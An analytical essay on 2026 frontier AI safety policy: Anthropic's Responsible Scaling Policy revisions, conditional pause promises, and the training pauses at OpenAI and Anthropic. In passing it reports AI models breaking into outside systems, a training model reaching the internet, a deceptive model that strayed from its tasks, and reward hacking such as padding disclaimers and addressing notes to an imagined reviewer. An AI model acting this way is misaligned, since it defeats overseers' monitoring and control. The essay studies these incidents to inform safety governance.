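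OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Three other large developers published policies in 2025. In February, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own recommended safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The same month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, if it couldn't reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this promise depend on rivals too, because a model can't uniquely enable an attack if another company's model would do just as well. In August, xAI described temporarily shutting down a system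 if leaving it running would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. This applies to a system already in operation, so it is much narrower than a promise to stop training.

### What Anthropic removed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced almost all of the old policy. Anthropic no longer describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The table shows the main differences.

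| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready in time | Anthropic pauses, unless rivals are going ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must delay only in certain situations involving competitors |
| Protection against theft by governments' hackers | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended to the whole industry |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Two thresholds | One threshold, similar to the higher of the two |
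| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Left out |
| Published reports | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

The lower of the two research thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. So Anthropic removed the threshold just as its models were approaching it. It had already promised, though, to publish a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

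Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It promised to maintain its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It turned its stricter safeguards for future models into recommendations to the industry, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### What replaced the pause rule

The new risk reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. If it thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because rivals would impose that risk anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision,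 both the board and Anthropic's independent trust must approve the report.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. It describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. Williams and Freund mainly object that, under the new system, Anthropic sets the goals, judges the results and decides what to redact. Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report only if it has redacted a significant part of the report and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the research threshold.

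The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, which covers three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.
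- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match it at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

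The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that when its models reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the US government had moved towards prioritizing competitiveness and growth.

Finally, some of the safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

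Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also defended it on the grounds that the old rules gave Anthropic a strong reason not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Declaring it would have required extremely costly safeguards or a pause, so staff would have been under pressure to interpret borderline results as safe. In the calculation from the first section, such a rule raises K, the cost of acting on an alarm, to the point where the company would prefer not to receive one.

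In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third safety level for the first time. In the same month it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from that level's security standard. Anthropic said the threats in question didn't call for such protection. That may be right, but the timing is what one would expect if a company found a rule hard to meet and changed it. The episode also shows a rigid rule working well, because the need to meet the standard led Anthropic to build better filters for dangerous questions and answers.

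Dropping the pause rule isn't the only way to solve the incentive problem. Someone with no stake in the schedule could decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund suggest smaller steps that Anthropic could have taken alone, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

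Many people had understood the old policy as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast, like Ulysses. When somebody complained that the 2023 policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them.

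In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have got the impression that the promise was binding, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

The critics' complaint is that people relied on Anthropic's promise and that Anthropic benefited from their trust. Habryka still thinks the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, and Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic announced the change before it had to break the rule. Mowshowitz sees little reason to treat the new commitments as more than statements of intent, though he has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

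Judging by the documents alone, Karnofsky is right that there was an exception. But the 2024 exception applied when a rival was going ahead without equivalent safeguards, while version 3.0 lets Anthropic be the first to cross a threshold. This change is much larger than most readers of the old exception would have expected.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a strict one that the company wouldn't follow. They also value the risk reports, particularly for internal models. Even so, they think dropping the rule makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and a report in which it admits a high risk and then justifies the release would attract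 much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding the reports.

### The revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, from April, it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment even in situations that Appendix A doesn't cover. This makes the company's intentions clearer but doesn't oblige it to do anything, and Anthropic said the change wasn't significant. Since version 3.2, the independent trust can request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval when choosing reviewers.

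Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, narrowed access to unredacted risk reports. At least 200 employees must now see them, instead of everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic must also now disclose every redaction in the public version.

The most important revision concerns the threshold for automated research. In version 3.0, a model met it if it could compress two years of AI progress from the period 2018–2024 into one. Under version 3.4, there are two ways to meet it. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

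1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. Automated research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

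Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year Anthropic uses 3 times as much computing power as the year before and becomes 3 times as efficient with it, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years would give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain, so Anthropic would have to achieve that in one year to meet the threshold. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough, since they may still have to wait for computing power.

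Anthropic also decided not to count cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. If the rate of progress would have halved without AI but stayed level with it, AI would be doubling the rate, yet progress wouldn't be speeding up. This exclusion fits the threshold's purpose of catching the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It also means that a company could depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold.

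### The threshold Anthropic met in November

A real case soon arose under the new policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's S-1 filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

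Anthropic had judged a day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model didn't meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. That judgment is compatible with the later statement, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model. The words "observe or expect" allow the company to act on a forecast, which is useful because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished.

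But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, and its forecasts were among the material it kept METR from publishing. METR reviewed the company's August risk report and agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, even though it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

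Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. Its plans at this point are to:

- carry out ambitious research on security;
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from its own models;
- examine its models systematically for misaligned behaviour;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
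- report on all of this, subject to outside review.

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, met its goal for finding weaknesses on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole do much more at this threshold, including making a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor malicious insiders could use a model to cause a catastrophe.

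Appendix A probably didn't require a delay either. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no rival would soon have a similar model. There is also no strong public evidence that every such rival has contained catastrophic risk. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 that same month with weaknesses it had only partly fixed. The third situation never requires a delay. Therefore, none of Anthropic's promises to delay applies to the race it is in, where companies are close together and can't see each other's safeguards.

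It isn't clear whether the promises tied to "highly capable" models now apply, which also matters for outside review. The policy uses that term only for a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has concluded that its rate of progress has crossed the threshold, but it has not named a model.

In its 10 November filing, Anthropic also told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that it would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Version 3.4 was still the current policy on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Amodei disclosed in November that the company had delayed its next pretraining run, but the policy does not appear to have required the delay.

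Under version 2.2, a similar finding could have had far greater consequences. The higher research threshold used roughly the same measure, and people at Anthropic understood it to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic would have had to pause, restrict its models, use the exception for careless rivals, or conclude that its models hadn't reached the threshold. That threshold depended on what a model could already do, so a forecast might not have triggered it.

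The episode partly supports Karnofsky's defence, since Anthropic declared the threshold early, based on a forecast, nine days before it went public. But it made the declaration in a filing that was legally required to warn investors of serious risks, and the declaration didn't oblige it to slow down. Because the admission had few consequences for Anthropic, it is weak evidence that the company would make one with serious consequences.

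### How much does a conditional promise restrain?

Promises that depend on rivals differ in what happens when nobody knows how careful the rivals are. Suppose a company's model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready on ten occasions. Its rivals are clearly careful on one of them and clearly careless on three. On the other six, the company can't tell.

| Promise | Times the company must stop |
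|---|---|
| Stop whatever rivals do | 10 |
| Stop unless rivals are clearly careless | 7 |
| Stop only if rivals are clearly careful | 1 |

The second promise resembles Anthropic's policy from October 2024 and OpenAI's clause from April 2025. The third resembles the situation in Appendix A where competitors are careful. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less, but now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. In the example, most of the difference comes from the six unclear occasions, when the evidence is thin and the decision depends on who has to prove their case, as it did on the night before the Challenger launch.

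If the company were willing to stop only twice, it would break the first promise eight times, the second five times and the third never. It would look most trustworthy under the promise that restrained it least, so a clean record of keeping promises is weak evidence of how willing a company is to stop.

A conditional promise can still help when each company would stop if the others did, as in the assurance game, because it gives rivals reason to expect that their caution will be matched. But one company has to be cautious first and prove it. Otherwise, if every company has only promised to match the others' safeguards, they can all race without breaking their promises.

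## What happened when AI companies paused in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work because of safety concerns in 2026, with no assurance that their rivals would do the same. Sam Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Over the summer, both companies had disclosed that their models had accessed outside computer systems without permission during tests. The table compares four pauses and one model that OpenAI withheld.

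| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A break-in by its models, and signs that Astra was very good at hacking | A model in training got online | Poor results in safety tests | Break-ins by its models | No incident |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | A release planned for October | Riskier reinforcement learning, and cybersecurity tests | The start of pretraining |
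| What continued | Smaller training runs | ChatGPT and services for developers | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra | Other reinforcement learning | Sale of current models |
| Length | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | 6 to 11 days | Until GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in November | Several weeks | At least six weeks |
| Condition for resuming | For the largest run, more evidence that models behave as intended | A confirmed repair and more security tests | Meeting OpenAI's standards | New monitoring, and a review of the riskiest tasks | Better security and better-behaved models |

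### OpenAI's August pause

Immediately after the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could restart. On 7 August it paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased model that might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws by itself. It also delayed Astra's wider release, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports. OpenAI told the White House about the delay. Astra had played no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

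On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) revealed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Staff had used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and extend the monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs gave more evidence about how the models behaved. OpenAI didn't say when it would restart the largest run or how much evidence would be enough. Its November agreement with METR suggests that a run of that size was going ahead by then.

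OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't say how much it spent. The monitoring is ongoing, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, unlike at NASA on the night before the Challenger launch. It also makes small pauses routine, so nobody has to persuade senior managers to make an exception.

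More tests confirmed the warning about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, a first for an OpenAI model, and described stronger safeguards for its release. The delay therefore gave OpenAI time to add protection, but OpenAI didn't withhold the model permanently despite the confirmed danger. Even with the delay, Astra impressed customers that quarter.

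### Six to eleven days in September

On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet when it was supposed to be offline. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September. Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. The wider pause therefore lasted between 6 and 11 days. Customers could use ChatGPT throughout.

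OpenAI's safety case for this training assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption turned out to be false, but the monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Writing the assumptions down probably made it easier to stop, because the incident had disproved one of them and staff didn't have to argue about whether it mattered.

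OpenAI had spent the two-week pause in August strengthening both its barriers and its alarms. In the incident about a month later, a model got through a barrier, but the alarm worked. OpenAI had said in August that it was still introducing the stronger barriers, so it had ended the pause before finishing the work the pause was meant for.

In September OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more training against such behaviour, even though the old run's rewards had already penalised it. It also barred internet access for all frontier training.

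OpenAI could resume once it had confirmed the repair and made further attempts to break its own defences. OpenAI itself decided that it had met this condition. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's own checks hadn't removed these weaknesses, though the ban on internet access may have made them less dangerous. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

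### Releases that companies held back

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

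OpenAI paused training in August and September after incidents, but it delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. Acting on test results is better than waiting for incidents, and it was easier to do with releases. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost a month or two of sales of a slightly better model. In the earlier calculation, this means K was low, so the alarm could change the decision.

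OpenAI released the replacement with weaknesses it had only partly fixed. Its standards therefore allow some known faults, and outsiders can't easily tell how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was.

Anthropic also held back a model over security. In April, it said Mythos was too powerful to release widely, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### What Anthropic stopped before November

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes several smaller pauses. The earliest came in February, well before the summer's disclosures, when Anthropic saw signs that its Mythos Preview model was learning to collect rewards without doing its tasks properly. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" when nobody had mentioned one, and it added large numbers of disclaimers to score well on honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to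 a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the tasks. It lost little work because it caught the fault early.

By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its staff could check them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April the company paused all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. It withdrew more than 10% of them because of faults and restored each one only after a repair and a new review.

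In the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its old work, which most did by early summer. Anthropic set these criteria before the work began, which made it harder for a team to decide halfway through that it had done enough.

After its models' break-ins came to light, Anthropic paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own cybersecurity tests. By 31 August most of the training had restarted with a new monitor, but some tasks were still awaiting human review.

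Anthropic suspects that its work on the training tasks prevented worse incidents. In a related experiment, researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that they knew a model could cheat on. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models behaved much less badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

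This is good evidence that faulty tasks can make a model dangerous. It is weaker evidence of what the April freeze achieved, because ordinary training would never have consisted of 80 known bad tasks. Some faulty tasks also stayed in use because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

### The November delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the delay. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explains that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment for the next generation of models than it had at the time, so it put off the run until it could improve both.

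*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to safety work. This makes the delay a bigger setback than its six weeks suggest, because those staff could otherwise have used the time to prepare a better run, and Anthropic might have lost little by starting late. Anthropic still sells all its current models.

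Unlike the other pauses, a delay before pretraining lets a company change the data or the training method before the run starts, when changes are easiest. There are also no weights yet for anyone to steal. But Anthropic will have less evidence about how the new model behaves than OpenAI had about Astra, because the model can't be tested until it has been trained.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also reports Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, which applies at the other end of training. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, and Amodei would like the law to require a longer one, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

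A two-week wait is a modest restriction. It is less than a fifth of the time between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. The wait guarantees testers about twice as long as they had with GPT-4o, which is enough to find obvious faults before the new model starts work on its successors. It wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's September incident, because that happened during training.

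### Who could check?

Outsiders mostly learned about these pauses too late to observe them. OpenAI announced its two-week August pause when it was apparently already over, and Anthropic described its own pause after most of the training had restarted. OpenAI announced the September pause while it was under way, but reported the restart 22 days after it happened.

Late disclosure can mislead rivals as well as the public. According to Axios, Anthropic was insisting in mid-August that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic later said it had paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks around that time, so the pause was very probably under way when it made the earlier claim. The company may have meant only that it didn't need to slow down overall, but OpenAI would have had good reason to think that OpenAI was stopping alone. In an assurance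 game, that mistake could restart a race that neither company wants.

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI had two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its systems, and Anthropic arranged a review by METR. These reviews were about what had gone wrong and whether the defences were sound. A reviewer would need different access to confirm that a company had stopped a training run and hadn't moved the work elsewhere.

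Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, welcomed the August pauses but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" to replace ad hoc decisions (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic also says that pacing across the industry should be verifiable, but it treats pacing within a company as a series of decisions the company makes for itself.

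The November delay may be easier to check. Amodei says that embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and someone with access close to an employee's could probably notice a large pretraining run. Judging whether Anthropic is ready to start one is harder, because evaluators have little to measure against unless the company spells out what its "higher standard" requires.

### Caution, publicity or retreat?

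The pauses suited the companies in some ways. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers leave. Both were preparing to sell shares, and the break-ins had made them look careless. A short pause could reassure customers and politicians with little loss to the company. A company whose product wasn't ready could also present the delay as caution. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that deceives people and strays from its tasks is a poor product as well as a dangerous one.

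In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety matters more than "any company's momentum". He also said that OpenAI had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring, and that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Anthropic's strategy depends on getting attention for this, and Amodei doesn't deny wanting it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, so that those companies will copy the practices. The essay presents Anthropic's voluntary steps, including the delay, as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", and on this view a pause achieves less if nobody hears about it.

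Publicising a pause is weak evidence of a company's motives, and what the company gave up is better evidence. OpenAI abandoned a training run and took on lasting monitoring costs. Anthropic discarded training in February and froze its tasks in April, months before the post that describes these actions. Both companies appear to have been worried about their models. Anthropic announced its November delay 11 days after its shares began trading, which counts against the idea that the delay was meant to advertise the share sale. However, a company that feared putting investors off would also have waited until after the sale.

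Employees may also have influenced the pauses. In July, more than 1,100 staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Some people in the industry attributed the August pauses to the letter. One was Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who added that companies should act "proactively" next time. The letter can't explain OpenAI's first restrictions, which came immediately after the break-in, but it may have made the later ones easier to announce.

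The government applied little pressure of its own. The week OpenAI stopped training for the second time, President Trump said the United States wasn't going to be "putting on brakes".

Not every incident led a company to announce a pause. Meta had also disclosed a hack by one of its models, but at the start of September OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had revealed a pause in training.

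The 2026 cases show that AI companies can pause despite competition. Two close rivals stopped valuable work, and both went on to release models or sell shares. But the pauses with a known end lasted weeks, which in most cases was long enough for engineers to fix the immediate problem. None of these pauses shows what either company would do if the repair took a year or a rival was about to overtake it.

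Anthropic's delay could become a harder test. No incident prompted it, and Amodei has said only that it will last "at least" six weeks. If Anthropic's security still falls short in January, the company will have to either push back its new date or go ahead without meeting its new standard.

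## What does a delay cost, and what does it buy?

A company that wants to stay ahead can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, and in late 2026 the leads were short. Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym, says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American lead over China in AI research at a few months. Outsiders can't measure these leads exactly, because companies may have stronger unreleased models.

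### Spending a lead

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, uses "burning a lead" to mean slowing down to work on safety without falling behind. A company with a three-month lead can stop completely for three months, or work at half speed for six, before the lead is gone.

A lead can also shrink while the leader works at full speed. If a rival's own AI doubles the pace of its research, the rival closes a three-month gap in three months, or in six weeks if the leader stops. Rivals can also catch up by stealing a model's weights or by distilling the model, which means training their own model on its answers. Parrack argues that an American lead is illusory if China can take most of it overnight in these ways. The first weeks of a delay are therefore probably best spent on security, which protects the rest of the lead.

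Followers that copy the leader also depend on its progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will have weaker models to distil and less to steal. A lead over a rival that depends on copying should therefore last longer than the simple calculation suggests.

Parrack thinks the American advantage in computing power, about nine to one, matters more than a research lead of a few months. One leading American company might have 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which could make its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two are equally capable. Even after giving up its whole lead, the American company could keep pace using less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety and customers. The argument is weaker if China pools its computing power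 or export controls fail, and it doesn't apply to a company whose closest rival is also American.

### How much later would dangerous AI arrive?

The AI Futures Project has a model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over the research. The group expects AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). On 1 December, Lifland used the model to estimate what Anthropic's delays and Amodei's proposals would achieve. A day later, Gould and Bostock used it to estimate how long a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

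| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
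| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Lifland assumes that the 60–90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. He also stresses that the figures are medians of wide distributions.

The first figure is surprisingly small, given that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". It makes more sense when one follows what happens during the delay:

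1. The company doesn't start the run, but its researchers go on working with the models they have.
2. They find better training methods during the six weeks.
3. The run starts in January with those methods, and produces a better model than a November run would have.
4. The main loss is six weeks of the new model's help with research.

Suppose the new model would make research 5% faster. During a 42-day delay, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 42/1.05 = 40 days with the new one, so the delay sets research back two days. In general, if a new model makes research g times as fast, going without it for W days sets research back W(1 − 1/g) days.

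A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to one model after another, including later models that may speed up research much more. If a new model makes research 50% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back 4.7 days and a 60-day wait sets it back 20. These delays add up across models, but each is much shorter than the wait itself because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

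Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. Moving staff to safety work, as Anthropic also did, slows research in a way that a late start doesn't. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models, and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

The dates in the model are much less certain than the reasoning. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a version in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a result will be useful in the real world. That one assumption moves the automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, which is four times the longest delay in the table.

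Without using a model, Olle Häggström reached a similar conclusion about the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses control, and that nothing advances during each wait. Six 14-day waits therefore add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half of that because they assume research continues during the waits. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the only sensible thing is to stop.

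The delays also fall short by Amodei's standard. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even the 60-day wait, which Anthropic hasn't adopted, would gain about a third of a year. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power would gain about a year, because it slows the research itself. They think even that is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover.

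Short delays seem to cost developers little money. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay to the pretraining run. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

### What the time can buy

A delay that hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives can still be useful if it lets the company finish a safeguard in time. Anthropic wants to improve the security around its weights before January's run produces new ones, and whether it succeeds matters far more than the two or three days.

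Repairs take the least time, and companies made them reasonably well during their 2026 pauses. The alarms that OpenAI strengthened in August detected the next breach, and Anthropic removed many faulty training tasks during its April freeze. But both companies resumed with work left to do.

Repairs may even save time. Parrack argues that failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that a steadier pace might have prevented them. OpenAI has also had to notify more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. If Parrack is right, some pacing causes no overall delay, but no company has tried it for long enough to find out.

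In six weeks, a company could fix known security holes and limit who can access the model's weights, but it probably couldn't keep out a determined state's hackers. Doing that takes much longer, and the company would probably need a government's help.

How long alignment research takes depends on who does it. Carlsmith considers human researchers too scarce and slow to solve a hard version of the problem quickly, so he puts most of his hope in AI that can safely do alignment research. Some people would rather use a pause to enhance human intelligence first, because they doubt that today's researchers are clever enough. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade. A delay of a few months therefore helps alignment mainly if AI can do much of the work and the company gives it enough computing power.

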